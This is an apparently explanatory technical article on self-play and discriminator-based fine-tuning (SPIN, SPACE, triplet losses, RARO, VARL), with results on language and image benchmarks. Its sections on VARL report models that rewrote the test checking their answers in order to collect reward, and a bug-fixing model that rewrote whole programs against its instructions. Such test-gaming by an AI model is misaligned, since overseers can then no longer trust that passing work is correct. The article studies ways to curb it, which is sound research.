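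$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_t) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z}\,p_t\, e^{f/\lambda}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities $p_t e^{f/\lambda}/Z$ add up to one. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best $\pi$ makes the remaining KL term zero, which gives $\pi = p_t e^{f/\lambda}/Z$.

That distribution might be one no language model can represent. Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by allowing only scoring functions of the form $f = \lambda \log (p_\theta / p_t)$. With this choice $p_t e^{f/\lambda}$ is just $p_\theta$, so the opponent's best move is to become the model that the main player has already trained. Both moves collapse into a single loss:

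$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With the logistic loss, SPIN uses the same formula as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, but with different inputs. In DPO, $y$ is the reply that a judge preferred and $y'$ the one the judge rejected, while SPIN takes $y$ from the approved file and $y'$ from the previous model. Both methods start from a reward with a KL penalty, solve for the best model and rewrite the reward as a log ratio. In DPO, this lets developers train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. SPIN also repeats the procedure with new negatives, and its theory allows other decreasing convex losses.

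The log ratio therefore estimates how much better one reply is than another when it is fitted to a judge's choices, but it estimates the log of the density ratio when it is fitted to SPIN's pairs. If the supervisor prefers the replacement offer to the plain refund, DPO will raise the share of replacement offers relative to plain refunds. SPIN will lower that share, because the clerks write plain refunds more often than replacement offers and the model doesn't yet.

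Chen and colleagues also prove where a fully trained round ends up:

$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model reaches the approved distribution in one round. With $\lambda = 2$, it moves part of the way, from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) to about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26, 0). With $\lambda = 0.5$, it overshoots to (0.66, 0.24, 0.11, 0), which makes the plain refund too common. The next round reduces its probability, leaving the three remaining replies at one third each. The model then alternates between these last two distributions indefinitely.

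Each round, if trained to its exact minimum, multiplies the remaining gap in log-probabilities by $1 - 1/\lambda$, so repeated rounds converge only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Chen and colleagues say the process converges naturally, and recommend a larger $\lambda$ for stability as the model gets close to its target. In practice, developers stop each round long before the exact minimum, which is one reason smaller values can still work.

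### SPIN's experiment

The team began with Zephyr-7B-SFT-full, a seven-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same collection, had the model write a reply to each, and trained it for two passes over the resulting pairs. They did this four times. From the second round on, they added the previous round's negatives to the new ones, bringing each round's total to 100,000.

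The average score on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 after the next three. On MT-Bench, where a stronger model grades conversations out of ten, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78.

Two comparisons suggest that the generated replies helped. More passes of supervised fine-tuning on the full 200,000 conversations added less than one point, and training longer on the first round's negatives did not match a second round with new ones. After one round, SPIN reached an average similar to that of a version of Zephyr trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, and after two rounds its average was higher.

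One round also removed the percentages from the model's answer to the question about commuters in Southampton. Like the approved answer, the new one opened with an admission that the model had no access to the latest statistics. This fits the density ratio account, since the model had produced too few admissions of ignorance.

The experiment dates from January 2024, and its comparison between methods is now more interesting than its scores. The six tests have fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about human preference. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed target limits how much the method can improve a model, because a model that matches its examples can learn nothing more from them.

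### When approved and generated replies coincide

When the model's reply to a prompt matches the approved one word for word, the two log ratios in SPIN's loss cancel. The pair then contributes $\log 2$ whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero. *SPACE*, published in December 2025, attributes SPIN's unsteady later rounds to this. As the model's replies approach the approved ones, the loss flattens, and if they all match, every setting of the parameters gives the same loss.

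This is exactly true of identical replies, but long replies rarely match word for word. Chen and colleagues proved that when the two distributions coincide but individual replies differ, the average loss still has a minimum at the current model. However, that minimum is shallow. Near it, the loss rises by about $\lambda^2/4$ times the variance of $\log(p_\theta/p_t)$. This rise is a hundred times smaller at $\lambda = 0.1$ than at $\lambda = 1$, so random variation in a finite sample can easily move the model off its target.

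Another weakness of a loss that depends only on the gap between two scores is that it can improve while the approved reply becomes less likely. Suppose a round of training lowers the log-probability of the approved reply by 5 and that of the generated reply by 20. The gap has widened by 15, so SPIN's loss has improved, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the approved reply. The lost probability has gone to replies in neither group. *SPACE* reports that in SPIN's first round, the scores of both approved and generated replies fell, and the gap grew because the scores of the generated replies fell faster.

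The remedy in *SPACE* is to go back to noise contrastive estimation and score each kind separately. With $s_\theta(y) = \log(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_t(y \mid x))$ and $\mu$ generated replies for each approved one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_\theta(y)\big] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D_\theta(y'))\big], \qquad D_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{1 + \mu\,e^{-s_\theta(y)}}$$

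An approved reply with a low score now adds to the loss, whatever the score of the reply it is paired with. If the two replies are identical and $\mu = 1$, their combined loss is lowest at a score of one half, which leaves the reply's probability unchanged. Over all replies, the loss is lowest at $p_\theta = p$, and a model that has reached the approved distribution stays there in the next round. In the experiment, the scores of approved replies rose during training.

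*SPACE* compares its method with SPIN on Mistral-7B, using 50,000 UltraChat examples, five rounds of training and ten tests. Under SPACE, the average score rose in every round, from 48.42 to 52.43. Under SPIN, it peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57, almost where it started. About three quarters of SPACE's gain came from three tests, which covered following instructions (23.63 to 35.90), truthfulness (42.62 to 51.86) and school mathematics (37.68 to 46.02). Scores on difficult science questions and general knowledge hardly changed. SPACE also beat supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples.

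Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise generating as much noise as possible, but this helped only at first. With three generated replies per approved reply instead of one, the average after the first round was 51.25 rather than 50.18. The advantage was gone by the third round, and seven generated replies did no better than three. On eight H100 processors, each round took about four hours with one generated reply, eleven with three and eighteen with seven.

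### Adding the first model's outputs

Some of the same researchers tried a different repair in January 2026. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds a third reply to each pair, $y_0$, which the model wrote before any self-play began. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y) - \alpha\log p_\theta(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y') - \alpha\log p_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

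where every probability is conditional on the prompt. The part with weight $\beta$ favours the latest model's replies over the original model's. Even if the latest replies become identical to the approved ones, they will still differ from the original ones, so the loss doesn't go flat.

The loss also doesn't need a frozen copy of the previous model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* argues that SPIN's log ratios are a flawed reward, because a reply's probability can rise a lot relative to the previous model and still be low. In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower probability.

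That observation is less damaging than it looks, because a model's own samples tend to be replies it assigns high probability, and the density ratio isn't meant to rank replies by probability. Removing the frozen copy also has a drawback. With $\alpha = 1$ and the small $\beta$ term left out, the loss is now lowest when $p_\theta$ is proportional to $p/p_t$ instead of equal to $p$. If the shop's model has already reached the approved shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, another round trained to completion would make the three replies equally common. So the triplet loss doesn't have SPACE's guarantee that a correct model stays correct, although short rounds may never get far enough for this to matter.

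Even so, the measured results were good. The table gives the average test scores from both papers. The papers use different starting models and partly different tests, so only rows with the same starting model are comparable.

| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
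| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B | Triplets | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples brought Zephyr-7B's average score to 42.01. The triplet method passed that score in its second round with a quarter of the data. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from two of the ten tests, instruction following (2.76 to 31.08) and school mathematics. Without the original model's replies, the final average was 41.79. That is still above SPIN's average, so dropping the frozen copy also seems to have helped.

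The SPIN runs in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used only the newest 50,000 negatives in each round, whereas the original recipe from Chen and colleagues also kept those from the previous round. Older negatives serve some of the same purpose as $y_0$ in the triplet method, so SPIN might have been more stable with them.

### Asking the model directly

A language model can also act as a discriminator by answering a question. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give a model four real examples and have it write a new one. In a separate prompt, they ask the same model whether an example is real or fake. The example's score is the probability of the word "Real" divided by the combined probability of "Real" and "Fake". One update trains the model to answer correctly, and another trains it to write examples that get a higher score.

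With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 67.95% to 72.71%, while SPIN reached 69.29%. On science questions it rose from 48.04% to 53.02%, while SPIN reached 48.85%. On Python problems, where the training set had only about 120 examples, it rose from 72.37% to 75.10%, while SPIN fell slightly below the starting model. The margins of error are between one and two points, so the lead over SPIN is fairly clear on all three tests. Some of that lead probably comes from the new questions, because SPIN only generates new answers to old questions and began to overfit on these small training sets within four rounds.

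Before training, the model rated real and generated examples almost equally, at 0.99 on average. After one round, real examples scored above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. Real examples the model had never seen scored just as high, so it had not simply memorised the training set. Wu and colleagues read through the generated examples but could not find what distinguished them from real ones. The cues the model used may resemble the faint artefacts that Su and colleagues worried about in video.

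### Image models

For images, the frozen-copy method addresses a known weakness of maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for giving a real picture almost no probability, so a network too small to fit the data exactly spreads its probability widely, including over blurry or distorted pictures that resemble nothing in the data. Many of the model's samples come from these regions, so training against the samples as negatives lowers the probability there. Direct Discriminative Optimization aims to do this with a loss that has the same form as SPACE's with $\mu = 1$.

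A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished picture, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the log ratio from prediction errors. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture $y$ to get $y_\tau$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. The network in training and the frozen one both predict the noise, and

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} \;\approx\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[w(\tau)\Big(\|\epsilon_\theta(y_\tau,\tau) - \epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(y_\tau,\tau) - \epsilon\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

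with $w(\tau)$ as a weight. If the new network predicts the noise better than the frozen one, the picture counts as having become more probable. In practice, the team applies the loss to one random noise level at a time, which needs only one pass through each network.

Log-probabilities of pictures can run into the thousands, where the logistic function is nearly flat. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by a small number $\beta$, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and give the generated pictures a separate weight. As in SPIN, the small multiplier makes the exact optimum overshoot $p$. For a suitable choice of the weight on generated pictures, the optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\,p^{\,1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shop's model would write the plain refund 99.4% of the time. Zheng and colleagues rely on the early part of each round, when the gradient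 still points in a useful direction, then freeze the best version as the source of negatives for the next round.

The results are measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as an image classifier represents them; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the FID of a model that generates pictures by class fell from 1.85 to 1.30. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it fell from 1.60 to 0.97 for pictures 64 pixels wide and from 1.96 to 1.26 for those 512 pixels wide. Further training by the original method brought no improvement. A model that builds pictures token by token improved from 4.74 to 1.79 without guidance, a technique that is usually used to sharpen such pictures but doubles the computation.

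Each round took less than 1% of the original training, but reaching the best scores took dozens of rounds. Most of the benefit can come in the first few rounds. On the 64-pixel images, three rounds reduced the distance to about 1.31.

The positive examples in these runs were the photographs in the dataset, which no one had approved as good pictures. FID measures how closely the model's pictures match that dataset, and the density ratio trains the model to match it. The scores are strong evidence that generated negatives can bring a model closer to a given distribution, but finding out whether viewers would prefer the new pictures would require asking them.

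## Using the discriminator as a reward

SPIN and its relatives use the model as its own discriminator. An older family of methods keeps the discriminator as a separate network and uses its score as a reward. In the shop, training would go like this:

1. The model writes several replies to each letter in the approved file.
2. The developer trains the discriminator to tell the approved replies from the new ones.
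3. The discriminator scores each new reply, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.
4. The updated model writes a fresh batch, and the cycle starts again.

Image GANs don't need reinforcement learning. Changing a pixel slightly changes the discriminator's score slightly, so the generator can learn from the gradient passed back through the image. Text is made of discrete tokens, which block that gradient, so a text generator can instead be trained by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward. Most recent versions use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's replies to the same prompt. If the model writes eight replies, GRPO subtracts their average score from each reply's score. Training then raises the probability of replies that scored above average and lowers that of the rest.

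The discriminator has to keep training too. Of the four replies to the teapot letter, the first discriminator gives the plain refund the highest score, 0.714. With no KL penalty, a model that trains on that score for long enough will write only plain refunds. A discriminator refitted to such a model would score the plain refund at only 0.33 and the request for a photograph close to 1, because the model hardly ever writes the request. Frequent refitting corrects this overshoot while it is still small.

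### From robots to language models

The method comes from research on agents that act in an environment, such as robots. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed training an agent on an expert's recorded behaviour. Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods first inferred a reward from such recordings, then looked for behaviour that maximised it. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), many were slow because they had to solve a reinforcement learning problem at every step of the search for a reward. Ho and Ermon's discriminator instead evaluates pairs of a situation and an action. In the training loop described in the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent acts, the discriminator takes one training step, and the agent updates to act more like the expert.

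*DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) used a similar reward in the video game Minecraft. It paired agent behaviour with human behaviour from 25 recordings of tree-chopping and automatically labelled the human behaviour as better. The agent did about as well as those trained by rival methods. An earlier team labelled its comparisons the same way and found that the resulting reward didn't significantly improve its agent.

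Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with pretrained language models in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on questions with short answers, and it learned to answer briefly but not correctly. They also tried a mathematical workaround that lets an approximate gradient pass through the tokens, but the model then either repeated one token or stopped immediately.

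For two larger models of 1.4 billion parameters, the team rated replies to 30 prompts as good, average or bad, and added up the changes from the base model. Adversarial training on 570 approved examples raised one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 5. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,314 examples lowered scores by 2 to 21 points, depending on the model and the length of training. This evidence is weak because a coherent but false answer counted as good under the rubric, and the team compressed the models differently for the two methods.

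### Scoring replies by comparison

More recent methods usually train the discriminator on comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, from its text alone. This is adversarial distillation. Their discriminator gives each reply a score $d(x,y)$, which can be any number, and minimises

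$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(d(x,y) - d(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is the teacher's reply and $y'$ the student's. *GLARE* compares the positive example with $K-1$ generated ones at once:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{d(x,y)}}{e^{d(x,y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{d(x,y'_i)}}\right]$$

For both losses, the ideal score is the log density ratio, $\log(p/q)$, plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. The constant drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only differences in the log density ratio affect training. *GLARE* therefore cautions against reading the score as a calibrated measure of quality.

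*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the numerical score with a written judgement. Its method, RARO, uses a language model as the discriminator, or critic. The critic reads an expert's answer and a generated one, reasons about them in writing, and either names the expert's answer or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the best setting the team tried for mathematics, a tie gave the critic 0.55, so its best choice was to declare one whenever it was less than 55% sure which answer was the expert's. The answering model received 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

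Without a tie option, the critic has to pick randomly between two equally good answers, so the answering model's reward is random too. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on mathematics from 41.3% to 38.6%, and having the critic judge answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so only the second drop is reasonably clear.

### Frozen and refitted discriminators

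Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its replies, then froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat averaged about 330. With a refitted discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *GLARE* reports the same failure with a frozen discriminator. The model's outputs came to score well above the real examples, and training collapsed.

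Refitting the discriminator brings back the GAN problem of keeping it and the generator in balance. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-2, the model stopped learning once the discriminator classed nearly everything it wrote as fake. Chi and colleagues avoid this with a warm-up, in which the student first trains on the teacher's replies by supervised fine-tuning while the discriminator trains alongside it. A seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the discriminator's warm-up and 49.0 without it, compared with 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning alone. *TAD* (2026), which applies the idea to robots, has no separate warm-up for the discriminator, so this step may not always be necessary.

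A stronger discriminator doesn't necessarily help. When Chi and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter student a discriminator more than twice its size, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. *GLARE* deliberately pairs a seven-billion-parameter model with a three-billion-parameter discriminator. Another precaution is to keep old outputs in the discriminator's training data, so that it can still detect tricks the model used earlier. In RARO, leaving these out lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

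### Compared with supervised fine-tuning

The table compares two ways of using the same examples. In these experiments the discriminator, or critic, supplied the only reward.

| Source | Task and model | Measure | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Discriminator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Chat, Qwen2.5-14B | Score from GPT-4o | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | % correct | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 |
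| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | % correct | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 |
| Cai and colleagues | Poems, Qwen2.5-7B | % preferred to a human poem | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 |
| *GLARE* | Meetings, Qwen2.5-7B | % of comparisons won on usefulness | – | 58 | 66 |

The gain is clearest in mathematics and the number puzzles, where a program checked the answers. The examples there contain answers without reasoning, so supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer immediately. Maximum likelihood training could let the model reason first, but it would require summing the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to each answer, and there are far too many to sum. Reinforcement learning avoids this sum by letting the model reason before answering and rewarding the result. RARO's model began trying combinations of numbers and backtracking when they failed. When Cai and colleagues let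 it reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, its accuracy on the puzzles rose to 61.3%, whereas the fine-tuned model did not improve with extra length.

Models trained on the checking program's verdicts scored 57.7% on the puzzles and 66.2% in mathematics. Training with the critic as the reward achieved about 94% of the gain from those verdicts on the puzzles but only 60% in mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

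In chat, Chi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the adversarial student did, yet scored lower. It had copied less of what made GPT-5-Chat's replies good. The adversarial student scored 51.7, above GPT-5-Chat itself. But its replies averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 319 for the fine-tuned student, and a judge that favours long replies would favour this student. Human annotators also preferred the adversarial students, choosing them more than half the time and rejecting them less than 30% of the time in almost every comparison.

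In the *GLARE* experiment, a model reads the first part of a meeting's transcript and a question the meeting will take up, then writes the rest of the discussion. The data cover 2,207 real meetings. Three evaluators judged 50 examples for each pair of systems, and the table averages each system's results against the other four. On human-likeness, the average rose from 55% with supervised fine-tuning to 70% with GLARE. The evaluators still preferred the real continuation to GLARE's in 72% of comparisons on usefulness and 83% on human-likeness. They had read a summary of where the real meeting went, so they probably rated a continuation as more human-like if it matched the real outcome.

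Both *GLARE* and Cai and colleagues also compared their methods with training on pairs. GLARE beat SPIN on usefulness and human-likeness. When Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on pairs like SPIN's, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics fell to 36.9%, below where it started. Their own method seems to have done better because it used a separate critic that could work through the problem.

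Adversarial training may also reduce variety. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which a teacher produces ten possible outputs in several clusters, and a student can represent only one bell-shaped cluster. Supervised fine-tuning spread the student across all ten outputs, including those between clusters. Adversarial training concentrated it on outputs that the teacher often produced and the student could reproduce. If the shop's model were too small to learn every clerk's style, adversarial training might lead it to write fewer clumsy mixtures but drop some styles altogether.

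### Multiplying the score by a correctness check

Some tasks come with a program that can check part of the job. The shop might have one that compares the refund in a letter with the price of the order. Damani and colleagues designed their method for such tasks and call it VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. In full, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,D(\phi(y),x)$$

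where $c$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. The feature map $\phi$ selects what the discriminator sees. It might remove the model's reasoning from a reply, for example, or replace a story with a summary.

Because the reward multiplies $c$ and $D$, a reply earns little if either one is low. If the reward were the sum $c + D$, a letter with the wrong refund and $D = 0.9$ would earn almost as much as a correct one with $D = 0.1$, and a reply that passed by exploiting a flaw in the check would keep its full point even with $D$ close to zero. The product also needs no weight to balance its two parts. Since wrong answers earn nothing whatever their $D$, the discriminator can train only on outputs that pass the check and doesn't need to learn to spot obvious failures.

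The product also has a link to a distance between distributions. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the model's outputs that pass. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of the features $z = \phi(y)$ among the approved examples, and $q(z)$ their probability among the model's passing outputs. The best discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$, so the average reward is

$$\alpha \sum_z \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)} \;=\; \alpha\left(\frac12 - \frac14 \sum_z \frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{p(z)+q(z)}\right)$$

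The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 2 when they do not overlap. For the four teapot replies it is 0.549. If all four passed the check, the average reward would be 0.363. It would rise to 0.5 if the model matched the approved distribution.

Damani and colleagues considered other rewards based on the discriminator's score. One natural choice, the log of the density ratio, averages to minus a KL divergence, so its average is never positive. If that divergence is 1, a model that passes half the time gets an average reward of $-0.5$, one that always passes gets $-1$, and one that always fails gets 0. Training would therefore teach the model to fail. Two other candidates avoid this problem but can produce very large rewards for single outputs, which makes training erratic. The probability $D$ itself always lies between 0 and 1.

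Training steps follow the slope of this divergence only approximately. Each update treats $D$ as fixed and pushes each output in proportion to $D$, whereas the slope of the sum is $D^2$. Both favour the same outputs and level off when every score is one half, so the formula is still a good guide to where training is heading.

### Bugs, stories and a flawed checker

Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on fixing bugs in Python programs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 buggy programs, each with a human fix, and tested it on 500 others. A fix counted as correct if the program passed all its tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone did about as well, but it rewrote whole programs even though they had instructed every model not to rewrite the code from scratch. VARL's edits were close in size to human ones, measured by tokens inserted or deleted.

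The second experiment used 25,000 popular stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. No program can check a story, so a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, compared each generated story with a human one, and the generated story passed if Gemini chose it. The final evaluation used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with different instructions. VARL raised the share of stories that GPT-5.5 chose over the human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's judgments alone did slightly better, but it made the stories more alike. More than half of the stories from this method had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. VARL's mix of tones and styles was much closer to that of the human stories.

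That closeness is partly built in. The feature map for stories was a Gemini summary of tone, wordiness, imagery and other qualities, and GPT-5.5 then labelled the finished stories for some of the same qualities. In the summaries, Gemini also rated how coherent, engaging and original each story was, so the discriminator could learn from Gemini's opinion of the writing as well as from how people write.

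In the third experiment, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returned one file with its solution and another with the test for checking it, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. The training reward came from the returned test, so the model could get full reward by rewriting it. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and 10% of them cheated in this way. A model trained on the test reward alone soon learned to rewrite the test instead of solving the problem. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as training with a test that the model could not alter, and the model trained with it cheated about 1% of the time.

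VARL's model began to cheat around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of generated output. The density ratio supports this explanation, because if half the model's passing outputs cheat and a tenth of the examples do, an output that cheats scores 0.17 and one that doesn't cheat scores 0.64.

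By the same reasoning, a model that matched its examples perfectly would cheat 10% of the time, not 1%. Perhaps a model that has almost stopped cheating produces too few cheating outputs for reinforcement learning to reward. Either way, the low rate depended on most of the examples being honest.

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits looked human-written and could pass the tests. In the number task, adding them did much worse, because cheating still earned the point for passing even when the discriminator detected it.

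### Compared with a KL penalty

A more common way to keep a model close to its examples is to fine-tune it on them and then train it on the check with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tried this with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In the number task, all three models cheated more than 96% of the time. With stories, the strongest penalty kept the writing somewhat closer to the human mix, though not as close as VARL did, and reduced the gain in win rate.

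They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A file with a rewritten test can share most of its tokens and patterns with one that doesn't cheat. The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in 1% of its outputs. Moving to a model that always cheats, but is otherwise the same, adds a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty rises by 0.046, while the reward can rise by as much as 0.8. The team tested no penalty strong enough to outweigh such a gain, so the results show only that weak KL penalties fail.

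A penalty also keeps the model near a fixed starting point and its faults. In the story experiment, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the win rate and made the stories incoherent and repetitive. A discriminator compares the model's stories with the human ones, so it can push the model away from these faults.

### What the discriminator sees

Damani and colleagues also trained a story discriminator on the full text instead of summaries. This discriminator relied heavily on length. Story length swung widely during training because the model kept shifting toward whatever length currently scored well, and the discriminator then adjusted. The model also did worse with the Gemini judge than when the discriminator read summaries.

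Showing the discriminator too little context also causes problems. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with a reward for sounding human. They first used general-purpose models as judges, but the reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies grew strange. They then trained their own classifier. When it saw replies without the preceding conversation, it rewarded a human style even if the reply made no sense in context. To fix this, they took conversations between people, replaced the last reply with a generated one, and showed the classifier the whole exchange. Similarly, a discriminator that sees a clerk's letter but not the customer's complaint can't tell whether the letter answers the complaint.

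Even with suitable inputs, a discriminator may not learn to tell whether an output is correct. Damani and colleagues trained models on the discriminator's score alone in all three experiments. The bug-fixing model learned to make small edits but was no more accurate than before. The story model improved its win rate only slightly, and the number model rarely cheated but hardly got better at arithmetic. The team attributes this to the training examples, which all show the size of an edit but only imply its correctness.

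RARO's success on a similar number puzzle suggests that the type of discriminator also matters. VARL's discriminator has to give a probability immediately, while RARO's critic can work through the arithmetic before it decides. In RARO's mathematics experiment, removing the critic's written reasoning lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.9%.

Damani and colleagues say careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't remove it. They updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%, and drew half its generated examples from earlier in training. They also acknowledge that the choice of feature map strongly affects what the model learns to imitate. Each of their experiments had a check and at least 15,000 examples, and they leave noisier checks and smaller collections to future work. Their experiments therefore don't cover a case like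 the crockery shop, which has a few thousand letters and a program that can check only the refund.

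## When a generated output is wrongly labelled negative

Training against generated outputs assumes that an output the model wrote is worse than one people approved. Suppose the shop's supervisor would reject a voucher but approve the other three replies to the teapot letter. If the model offers the voucher with probability 0.4 and writes each of the other replies with probability 0.2, then 60% of its negatives are false negatives, replies she would have approved. If training then lowers the voucher's probability to 0 and changes the others to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, every negative is false, so the labels become less accurate as the model improves.

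The plain refund is still the most common reply in the approved file, but it now scores only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385, so the discriminator classifies it as generated. This is the right guess about origin, since eight of every thirteen plain refunds in the mixed pile come from the model, but it is wrong as a judgement of quality.

Refitting the discriminator can correct an overshoot like this one, but it can't help a good reply that is missing from the file. Suppose the supervisor would be glad to send a voucher, but no clerk has thought to offer one. A reply offering a voucher then scores zero in every round, so the model stops writing it.

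### Marks of origin

The gradient of SPIN's loss falls to zero once a model matches the approved distribution, but a separate discriminator can keep finding differences between approved and generated samples. It trains on a finite set of examples, and two finite sets of samples always differ somehow. Once quality no longer separates them, the discriminator comes to rely on whatever still does, such as phrasing, length or formatting.

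In the signature example, suppose the clerks sign with a first name in 90% of their letters and the model does so in 10%, and the letters are otherwise equally good. The best discriminator gives every signed letter 0.9 and every unsigned one 0.1. Rudeness is equally rare in both piles, so it doesn't affect the score, and a rude signed letter scores far higher than a kind unsigned one. If the model learns to sign, the refitted discriminator relies on another difference between the piles, much as Damani and colleagues' story discriminator kept adjusting to length.

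### Removing the false negatives

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the harm from such wrong labels in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions about coloured objects. They first ran ordinary adversarial imitation, which treats all of the agent's attempts as negatives. They then removed the successful attempts from the negatives, using BabyAI's ability to check whether an attempt succeeded. The agent never saw the results of these checks.

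The table gives success rates in percent when the team used between about 2,000 and 5,500 demonstrations per task, which is 1/64 of the number supervised copying needs to master each one.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised copying | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| All attempts as negatives | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| Successful attempts removed | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
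| Swapped instructions | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

The last row shows the team's remedy, which doesn't require judging whether each attempt succeeded. They paired each attempt with a different, random instruction, so that even a successful attempt almost certainly failed at its new instruction. They also trained a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut short. Without this second discriminator, the success rate on the hardest task was 91.4%.

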